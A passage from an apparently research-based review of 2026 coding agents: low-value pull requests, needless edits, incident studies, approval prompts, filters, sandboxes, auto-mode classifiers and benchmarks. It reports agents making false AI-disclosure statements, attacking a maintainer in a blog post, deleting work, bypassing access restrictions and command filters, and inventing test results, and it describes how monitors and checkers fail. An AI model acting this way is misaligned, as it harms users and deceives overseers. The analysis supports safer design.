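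But a merge doesn't prove that a change was worth making. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied requests in which agents claimed to make a program faster, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. By this measure, about a third of the merged changes were low-value, although nobody had marked them as slop. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs its tests did not cover.

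Maintainers seemed to rely partly on reputation. Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate rose from 31–37% to 70% as an agent built up a track record in a project, while including tests made no detectable difference. Relying on reputation is a reasonable shortcut for a busy reviewer, but it means merge rates reflect trust as well as quality.

### Tests in which the right answer is to change nothing

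Needless edits are hard to count in real projects because someone has to decide which edits were needed. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving an agent a report of a bug that has already been fixed, so that any edit to fix it is needless. Agents also try to fix such bugs in practice, and maintainers gave this as a reason for rejecting 18 of the slop requests.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, built 200 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs in Python projects. They applied the correct fix to each project, then gave the agent the original bug report. An agent passed if it left the program's code unchanged, though it could edit comments, documentation and tests.

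Across five models, agents made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, even though they could run the code and see the fix in the project's history. The wording of the instructions made a large difference for at least two of the models.

| Instruction to the agent | Needless edits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Needless edits, GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bug report alone | 35% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 43.5% | 63.5% |
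| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug reduced unnecessary edits only when the instructions also made clear that leaving the code unchanged was acceptable. More reasoning had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini. In some runs the agent confirmed that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway.

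Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that models make unwanted changes because of how they are trained. Most coding tasks in reinforcement learning require a change, so models are rarely rewarded for leaving code alone. A similar gap in the training tasks may explain why Codex models overwrote users' edits.

The better instructions also led agents to accept more faulty fixes. On 150 other tasks, the researchers applied a fix that did not work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases, and the instruction that allowed it to change nothing raised this to 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figure rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. These bugs were harder than average, but the agents were still poor at telling a working fix from a broken one. Permission to change nothing makes agents less likely to edit working code and more likely to leave broken code alone, without much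 improving that judgement. It did not reduce the share of bugs that agents fixed when no one had already tried to fix them.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran a smaller version with ten tasks, four models and five attempts at each task. The models edited correct code in 60% to 90% of runs. Three of the four models were older than those Gloaguen and colleagues tested, and the harness was very basic, which may explain the higher rates.

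A mistaken user can also set off needless edits. In the coding experiments from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), a simulated user complained about code that was correct. Agents edited it after 56–80% of these complaints, sometimes breaking it. When the agent first had to record its own claims about the work, separately from its reply, the range fell to 23–50%. Telling agents to stand firm worked badly, because one model then left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports.

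All these rates come from situations designed to elicit needless edits, so they don't measure how common such edits are in everyday work. There is less direct evidence about unrequested refactoring and duplicated code. Afroz and colleagues cite studies that associate AI tools with less reuse of existing code, greater complexity and more rewriting of recent work. Agents that often add unneeded code would produce this pattern, but so could hurried human developers, with or without AI.

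### Cheap to submit, expensive to review

When a user submits a needless edit to a public project, its maintainers have to review it. GitHub's February 2026 post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes the imbalance: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

In a hypothetical example, a contributor spends one minute directing an agent for each pull request, a maintainer spends 20 minutes reviewing it, and the project accepts one in 20. Each accepted change then takes the contributor 20 minutes and the maintainers six hours and 40 minutes, and the maintainers might have written it themselves in less time. The contributor has no reason to stop, because only the maintainers lose those hours.

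Real slop often takes less time than this. Half of the rejected requests that Raskin and colleagues collected were closed within about six and a half hours, and the median request had a single comment. But a maintainer has to look at each request to tell whether it is slop, and may reject a good one by mistake.

Contributors also benefit from submitting many changes, because employers look at GitHub profiles, which display a person's activity. In online discussions that Afroz and colleagues collected, developers described people "farming" contributions to improve their résumés, which is arguably a form of specification gaming. GitHub says that most contributors act in good faith, and that wanting to learn or be noticed is nothing new. But a well-meaning beginner with an agent can take up as much of a maintainer's time as someone farming contributions.

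The best-known example involves security reports rather than pull requests. For six years, the curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, paid rewards called bug bounties to people who found security flaws. Geerling (2026) writes in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that the useful share of reports fell from 15% to 5%. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, ended the bounties in January 2026.

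A security report is harder to dismiss than a pull request, because ignoring a genuine report could leave users exposed. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. If 5% of reports are genuine, checking the 19 worthless ones for each genuine one would take 38 to 152 hours.

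Bounties can encourage poor reports even though they pay only for genuine flaws. When an agent can write a report in minutes and the sender loses nothing if it is wrong, even a 5% chance of payment may make it worth sending. After a month's break, Stenberg reopened the programme without payments to remove this incentive. The Axios article appeared soon afterwards, too early to show whether the reports improved.

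Banning AI from such work would also prevent useful discoveries. The same article mentions Aisle, a company whose agent found three security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Maintainers want a way to make senders check their reports first.

Some agents now submit work with little or no human involvement. In February 2026, an agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it because the project did not accept submissions from agents. The rejection was quick, but it created more work because the agent reportedly published a blog post attacking Shambaugh, then apologised the next day.

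### Disclosure rules and bans

Many projects have responded with written rules on AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 AI policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two thirds require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, and nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

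The most common measure against slop in these policies is closing the request, followed by banning the sender and refusing fully autonomous agents. The Ghostty terminal project publishes a list of people who have sent bad AI contributions, and other projects can use the list. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, includes an instruction addressed to agents to remove the project from their list of targets.

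Disclosure is meant to help reviewers decide how closely to check a request. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) explains that without it, maintainers have to work out for themselves how a request was produced. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in only 13.9% of the slop requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked, though some of those projects may not have required disclosure. Disclosure also seems to count against a request, since in the infrastructure study, disclosed agent requests did worse than undisclosed ones in the same project. The disclosed requests may have been worse in other ways, but a contributor who sees this pattern has a reason not to disclose.

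Agents don't reliably follow projects' rules on AI contributions either. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes agents that prepared pull requests for projects whose policies banned AI contributions. Some ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. In some runs, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek models disclosed AI use but named Claude as the author, a false disclosure that an automatic check for missing disclosures would not catch. Feedback raised compliance with disclosure rules to above 90% for GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, but only to 55% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

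### Limits on pull requests

GitHub gave maintainers stronger controls in February 2026, letting them restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or turn them off altogether. Both options block all pull requests from outsiders, including useful ones.

In June GitHub added a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests a person without write access can have open in a project at once. Someone who reaches the limit has to close a request, or wait for a maintainer to merge or close one, before opening another. Requests that an agent opens count towards the user's limit, but drafts do not. Maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August GitHub began letting organisations set one limit for all their projects, according to its *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

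The published evidence that the limit works consists of testimonials. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers of three projects, including one from AutoGPT who says the limit made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub gives no figures for slop or review time before and after the limit.

The slop data suggest that a cap would let through much of the slop. The 454 flagged requests to Transformers came from 298 people, and the 291 to Click came from 256. Most of these people sent one flagged request each, so a limit of two or three would not have affected them. It would have affected the few prolific senders more, including one who opened 52 flagged requests across the projects studied. GitHub also acknowledges that a limit within one project does not stop a person from sending requests to hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring controls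 for this.

The monthly totals hardly changed after the cap became available, with 327 flagged requests in June and 335 in July. This is weak evidence that the cap is ineffective, because it is optional and the data don't show which projects turned it on.

### Automated triage

Projects can also use software to sort the requests before a person sees them. Some reasons for rejection are easy to check automatically, such as a failed build, missing evidence of testing or an ignored template. Bots flagged or closed 119 of the slop requests, mostly by applying simple rules like these. But a bot following fixed rules cannot tell whether a change is pointless, because that requires knowledge of the project.

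A size limit would be a poor way to filter out slop pull requests, because their median size is 37 changed lines and most would pass any reasonable limit. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) points out that a limit could also penalise large changes that a project needs, and suggests exceptions for requests linked to a known issue. However, two thirds of the slop requests already linked to one, so they would be exempt too.

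An AI reviewer can judge more than a fixed rule can. However, *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that adopting GitHub's Copilot reviewer increased both the number and size of pull requests from bots. The study compared maintainers who had adopted the reviewer with others who had not yet done so. If automated review makes it easier to submit changes, maintainers will use some of the time it saves to handle the additional requests.

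Practitioners also seem wary of using AI reviewers as a first filter. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 of them which measures they would be likely to adopt, and only 48% chose this one. Stricter automated tests had the most support, at 73%, followed by closing requests with obvious warning signs without reading them, at 71%. The survey shows what people are willing to try, which tends to be whatever takes the least effort, but not whether it works.

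### Newcomers

The main objection to these measures is that they also keep out beginners. Open-source projects need new maintainers to replace those who leave, and new maintainers usually start by sending a small, imperfect change. Such a change can look a lot like slop, and a first-time contributor has no track record to set them apart.

*You can contribute if you* (2026) reports why the Zig programming language project bans AI contributions. Reviewing a newcomer's first pull request often takes longer than writing the code would, but reviewers do it because the newcomer may become a regular contributor. If the newcomer only passes the review comments on to an agent, the project doesn't gain a contributor in return for the reviewer's time. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who described this as "free work for robots".

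By this argument, slop was already driving newcomers away before anyone restricted pull requests, because it made maintainers less willing to teach. The 18% fall in one-time contributors' merge rate could be due to worse submissions or less patient reviewers, and the data can't show which. If impatience is the cause, reviewers are already rejecting some good first attempts.

The measures differ in how many people they exclude. Turning off pull requests shuts out everyone who isn't already a collaborator, while a cap of one pull request still lets a beginner send a first change. Vouch, a system created by Ghostty's founder Mitchell Hashimoto, requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for new contributors before they can take part, which favours people who already know a maintainer. Six projects, including the web browser Firefox, reserve their easiest tasks for newcomers.

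GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and says this is why its controls are optional. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project closed to new contributors may look healthy for years, until its maintainers leave and nobody has learned to replace them.

They propose asking contributors to explain why a change is needed and which alternatives they considered. This should be easy for a beginner who has worked on the problem but tedious for someone sending dozens of requests. But an agent can write such an explanation too, and the researchers leave it to future work to study how quickly agents will learn to get past these questions. Hora and colleagues also say it is unclear how the current restrictions affect legitimate contributors, or whether projects can sustain them in the long run.

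## 2026: what incident reports show about approvals, filters and sandboxes

A pull request changes nothing until a maintainer accepts it, but an agent's changes on a user's own computer take effect immediately unless the harness blocks them or asks the user first. Two studies published in 2026 collected incident reports, and one also examined which safeguards had failed.

### Two collections of reported failures

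In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started with 16,586 issues (public bug reports and complaints) that users had filed on the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, narrowing the set to 789. Three people then read those and discarded installation errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

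The researchers rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. They rated 150 critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that took extensive work to repair. Together these were 326 of the 547 failures, or about 60%. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during a long debugging session and added 555 lines that did not work. In another, an agent chose an enterprise-grade cloud database for a small development dataset. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

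A failure could have several labels. In 221 cases the agent broke an explicit instruction, in 134 it carried out a destructive operation, and in 100 it got around an access restriction. In 86 it claimed to have done something without any evidence that it had. Al Hasan and Biswas label this "deception", but say that the word describes the output and not the model's intent.

More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that failures increase with the write access a task requires. This is plausible, but people may also use agents more for these jobs. About 65% of the bug-fixing failures and 68% of the setup failures were high or critical in severity, compared with 60% overall, which gives the conclusion a little more support.

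Zhong and colleagues covered only the misuse of files, but traced each case to its causes. Their 290 reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The team left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels themselves.

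Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses not shown to have harmed anyone. The impact figures, including the 40% rate of permanent loss, cover only the 207 incidents and attacks. Writes, such as emptying a file or replacing working code with placeholders, were the largest group at 44%, followed by deletions at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. Writes can destroy as much as wiping a drive does, though they get less press coverage.

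After causing harm, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% made false statements, such as invented test results or recovery steps. Users noticed at once in 83% of cases, but this figure is probably too high because people who never notice a loss don't report it.

### Why these counts are not failure rates

Neither study has the total number of tasks that agents carried out, so neither can give a failure rate per task. Al Hasan and Biswas say this explicitly. Their 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues they collected, which is a share of complaints rather than tasks. The reported rate would be about one in 18,000 if the failures came from 10 million sessions, and about one in 1.8 million if they came from a billion. Unreported failures would make the true rate higher in both cases.

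The counts can't be used to rank products either. Zhong and colleagues' reports include 97 about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, but this may only mean that Claude Code has more users or a busier issue page. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the concentration in their own data to these same two factors.

Incident reports are better evidence of how failures happen, because a single well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail in a particular way.

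### What caused the failures

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in the model, the harness and the user's decisions. Their counts in the table overlap because one accident can have several causes.

| Source | Cause | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| Model | Went beyond the scope of the task | 50 |
| Model | Misused a tool | 27 |
| Model | Ignored an instruction | 38 |
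| Model | Lost an instruction in a long session | 28 |
| Model | Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| Harness | Fixed rules did not suit the task | 130 |
| Harness | Rules for built-in tools did not cover the shell | 77 |
| Harness | Command filter misjudged a command's effect | 52 |
| Harness | Sandbox was too strict or too loose | 41 |
| User | Let the agent run without asking | 80 |
| User | Received a prompt that did not show the effect | 31 |

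An agent that deletes files the user asked it to archive has pursued the wrong goal. An agent has the wrong scope when it understands the task but goes beyond it. In one report, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. In tool misuse, the agent has the right goal and scope but writes the command incorrectly, as in the 2025 accidents with tildes and quotation marks.

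Asking the user "Do you mean all of these files?" could prevent a mistake about scope, but it would do little about a badly quoted command, because the agent would describe what it meant to delete, not what the command would delete, and the user would agree.

Ignored and lost instructions also need different remedies. An ignored instruction is in the model's prompt, but the model acts against it. Zhong and colleagues also classify instructions lost in a summary as model failures, but point out that a better model alone cannot fix these, since no model can follow an instruction it has not received.

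A harness can repeat important instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose harness inserts reminders at relevant moments in a long session. Longer context windows may also help. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest them as a possible reason that failures in which the agent lost track of earlier context fell in their data from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. They could not check this because many of the reports don't name the model version.

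Many developers keep standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of a session. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in such files and found that built-in controls could enforce only 4.4% of the rules, so users have to rely on the model to follow most of them. Permission settings can block a particular command, file or web domain, but they cannot express a rule such as "never commit secrets", because applying it requires inspecting a file's contents.

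The harness contributed to the incidents in 218 of the 290 reports, the model in 168 and the user in 105. Zhong and colleagues' sources may have inflated the harness's share, because people generally use a product's GitHub page to complain about the product. But the figures still suggest that in many cases a safeguard was in place but didn't work.

### Approval prompts

Only the user knows exactly what they wanted, so they are well placed to judge an agent's commands if they read the approval prompt and can tell what the command will do.

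Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%. This does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97% if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless.

In an experiment described in the August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

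Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic replacement for these prompts. The testers also had nothing to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But that doesn't readily explain why they got worse as the session went on. Researchers call this decline approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer many similar prompts stop paying attention to them.

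*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These developers did not approve actions more carefully than the others. The paper notes that people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without checking. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

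Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, and that about half of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt. In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

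Some developers have proposed using a user's past approvals to learn which actions to allow automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline more than trust. A system trained on such decisions could learn to allow the actions people approve when they are tired.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge a command. A prompt to run a project's setup script shows the script's name but not what it does. When asked to change one word in a file, Codex once proposed a command that also checked whether the file existed and searched for the result. The prompt included an option to stop asking about the editing program, which would have allowed that program to edit any file.

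Users seem to pay more attention when they have a larger decision to make. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is imperfect because users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. Still, it is a reason for agents to ask fewer questions and make each one easier to understand.

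### Command filters

A command filter compares the text of a shell command with a list of patterns. The harness then runs the command, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the match. Some filters are elaborate; Zhong and colleagues counted about 120 built-in rules and 4,700 lines of code in the filter for Codex.

The main weakness of a filter is that it checks a command's text rather than its effect. There are many ways to write a deletion, and no list covers them all. GitLab gave much the same reason in 2017 for not relying on a safer delete command. The same command can also have different effects in different places. A build command may be harmless in one folder and delete source files in another, because the build scripts differ.

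An agent can get past a filter without intending to evade it. When a command fails, agents usually try another way to do the same thing, and they may treat a blocked command like any other failure. *Let the Agent Do It?* examines what denying permission means when an agent can find another route.

Rules for the harness's built-in tools have a similar gap. A rule can stop the built-in editing tool from changing a protected file, but it doesn't apply to shell commands, which can change the same file. This gap contributed to 77 of the reports, more than any other failure of a specific safeguard.

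### Sandboxes

In a sandbox, the operating system blocks access to any file or network outside a permitted set, no matter how the agent writes a command. In early 2026, Codex and Cursor used a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in VS Code had one that users could turn on, and OpenCode had none.

Sandboxes can be too strict for normal work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors. When a command fails for this reason, Codex and Cursor offer to run it again outside the sandbox. The user then has to judge an approval prompt, and after enough of these prompts, some users turn the sandbox off.

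They can also be too loose, since an agent can still delete anything it is allowed to edit, including the user's uncommitted work.

Some developers combine several safeguards. OpenDev has five layers: written instructions, limits on which tools each agent can use, approval prompts, checks within the tools (including a list of dangerous patterns), and scripts that users can add to block actions. Bui describes these layers as independent, so if one fails, the other four still work. But several layers can miss the same problem. If a routine command starts a destructive script, the written instructions, the approval prompt and the pattern list could all miss it, because none of them involves reading the script.

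### Auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode in 2026 as an alternative to both constant approval prompts and no prompts. A classifier, which is a second language model, decides whether each risky action may go ahead.

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read files, and edits to files inside the project folder, without consulting the classifier.
2. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands and changes outside the project.
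3. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands.
4. A quick first stage answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about it before making the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block.
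6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it ends the session.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it that a dangerous action is fine. It also hides command output, partly because an attacker could plant instructions there. As a result, the classifier may lack information it needs. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier often cannot tell whose job it is. Anthropic later made an exception for Git, so the classifier can now check for uncommitted work before the agent runs a command that might discard it.

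Edits inside the project skip the classifier because users can review them with version control. Version control doesn't protect uncommitted work, although Claude Code can undo edits made with its own editing tool.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
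| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the mistaken blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is about nine actions out of 52, and with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The 52 also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. They leave out any that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

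In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history on the server.

Even a low rate of mistaken blocks can produce many of them, because most actions are harmless. Suppose one tool call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 calls, the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. If each mistake stopped the session, auto mode would be very annoying to use, so it makes sense to let the agent look for another approach.

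In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and an action that looks like a reasonable part of the task is harder to judge.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they do not measure the rate of harm in ordinary use.

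In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also recommended isolated environments and warned that auto mode's classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous.

### Classifiers and vague requests

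Independent tests suggest this warning is important. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode approved most of the actions that went beyond the intended scope, and many actions that changed something never reached the classifier.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran 128 similar tasks on newer versions of three harnesses with automatic approval (Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code). One task asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the current user's files, but the request did not include this limit. The agent also tried to delete someone else's files, and the automatic checker approved the deletion.

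During these runs, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked some permitted ones. There was no clear evidence that they could distinguish between the two.

The researchers then resubmitted the same actions to the checkers without carrying them out, once with the original request and once with an added sentence saying which objects the agent could change. The table shows how the added sentence affected the results.

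| Harness | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, scope stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the table can't be used to rank the products. The checkers were also somewhat inconsistent. In three rounds with the original requests, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

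Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's earlier commands. A checker could not have identified these rules, and could at best have detected that something was missing. This explains much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 17%, which came from actions that people had recognised as overreach. Users who hand over approval also give up a chance to prevent such actions, because they know which files they meant and could have rejected the deletion if they had read the prompt.

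A more capable checker model did not help much. With the original requests, it approved slightly more out-of-scope actions for Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, mistaken approvals fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more harmless actions.

Some mistakes remained even when the request stated the scope. When the researchers ran the same procedure with several models, checkers that couldn't see command output approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% for checkers that could. Auto mode hides this output from its checker to guard against planted instructions, which makes such mistakes more likely. Codex's checker sometimes recognised that an action lacked authorisation but approved it anyway because the damage seemed small or reversible.

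The added sentences came from the answer key and covered every relevant rule, which real users are unlikely to do. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the scope stated, the agents no longer proposed out-of-scope actions in any of the 384 runs, so there were none for the checkers to catch.

### Holding changes back with YoloFS

Approval prompts, filters and auto mode all require a decision before the command runs, when its effects may be hard to predict. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the normal filesystem (the part of the operating system that stores and finds files). YoloFS lets the agent and the user see what a command did before the changes become permanent. It works in five steps.

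1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS records any changes in a holding area and leaves the original files as they were. The agent's later commands work with the changed version.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in case going back was the mistake.
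4. If a command tries to open a file that the user's rules do not cover, such as a private key, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file.
5. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

For example, if an agent renames `draft.txt` to `final.txt`, edits it, and deletes `notes.txt`, the agent and the disk have different versions of the folder until the user commits.

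| File | For the agent | On the disk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `draft.txt` | Missing | Original |
| `final.txt` | Edited copy in the holding area | Missing |
| `notes.txt` | Missing | Original |

Discarding the changes empties the holding area, and both original files are still there. Committing them makes the disk match the agent's version.

YoloFS records changes in a log and marks each snapshot's place in it. To restore a snapshot, it uses the log to find that snapshot's version of each file. This avoids copying the whole disk for each snapshot and keeps normal file operations about as fast as usual, even after hundreds of snapshots. In a test on the Linux kernel source code, YoloFS took about 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

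Unlike Git, YoloFS covers every local file the agent can change, and the agent cannot reach the originals by using a different command. It currently runs only on Linux and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check the code's style also deleted source files. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without YoloFS, and did not tell the agent to look for damage.

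Without YoloFS, Claude Code allowed the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The real files were still intact in all three, and the user could have rejected the changes.

Codex asked in every task to run the command outside its sandbox. The researchers counted this as neither a success nor a failure, because the prompt did not show the damage and they could not say what a user would have decided.

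Claude Code completed 99% of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9. Each task involved only one operation, such as copying or deleting a file, so the results don't show how many questions a user would face in a long session.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026), from another research group, reports a larger test that included 102 dangerous runs with YoloFS. In 66 of them, the agent undid changes by going back to an earlier snapshot, and only 3 of those runs ended in harm. The agent never went back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

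YoloFS is therefore most useful when the user's final review catches what the agent missed, and neither test measured how well people do this. Users review once per session and see a list of actual changes, which should be easier to judge than hundreds of commands. But the list could be long. Someone in a hurry might commit everything without reading it, and any user could easily overlook one deleted file among 500 intended changes.

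Because YoloFS holds back the agent's changes until the user commits them, programs running outside it continue to use the old files, and a developer may not be able to try the changes in their usual setup before committing.

### What YoloFS cannot undo

YoloFS protects only local files. It can't take back an email or reverse a request to another company's service, so it would not have saved the PocketOS database. Narrow credentials, separate backups and delayed deletion are still necessary in these cases.

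It also can't undo the reading of a secret, so it still needs some approval prompts. These prompts name a specific file, but a tired user can also approve them without thinking.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could similarly show users an agent's effects, let them undo those effects, and ask them before allowing actions that can't be undone. The companies that run those systems would have to build these features themselves, as Railway did with delayed deletion.

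## Mid-2026: tests of how agents act on ambiguous instructions

Approval prompts, filters and sandboxes deal with actions an agent has already chosen. In 2026 several research groups tested how agents choose actions. They gave agents ordinary requests that left something out, or put them in situations where the obvious action was dangerous, and mostly let them act without asking permission.

Ji and colleagues introduced UnderSpecBench, the most tightly controlled of these tests, in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. The name refers to underspecified instructions, which leave open what to do, what to do it to, or how far to go. The tasks are routine software maintenance, such as deleting old branches, restarting services and rolling back releases.

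### How UnderSpecBench works

The benchmark has 69 task families, each based on a published incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. Within a family, the files, the available tools and the correct action stay the same. Only the wording of the instruction changes, in three ways:

- Clarity of intent has four levels. The clearest states the action in full. The vaguer ones leave out context and hint at a production system, so the agent has to judge whether the user really wants it to act now.
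- Certainty of target also has four levels, from the full name of one object to phrases like "the old one" that fit several.
- Blast radius has two levels. The instruction places the work either on a contained system or on a shared or production one, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, and 69 × 32 = 2,208 prompts in total. The researchers wrote the clearest version of each task by hand and produced the other 31 by swapping phrases.

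One family involves deleting stale branches. These invented instructions show how such a task can vary:

| What changes | Example instruction |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the clearest version) | Delete the branch `login-test-2` from the practice repository. |
| Target | Delete the old one from the practice repository. |
| Intent | `login-test-2` is still in the practice repository, and we release today. |
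| Blast radius | Delete the branch `login-test-2` from the repository that all our releases come from. |

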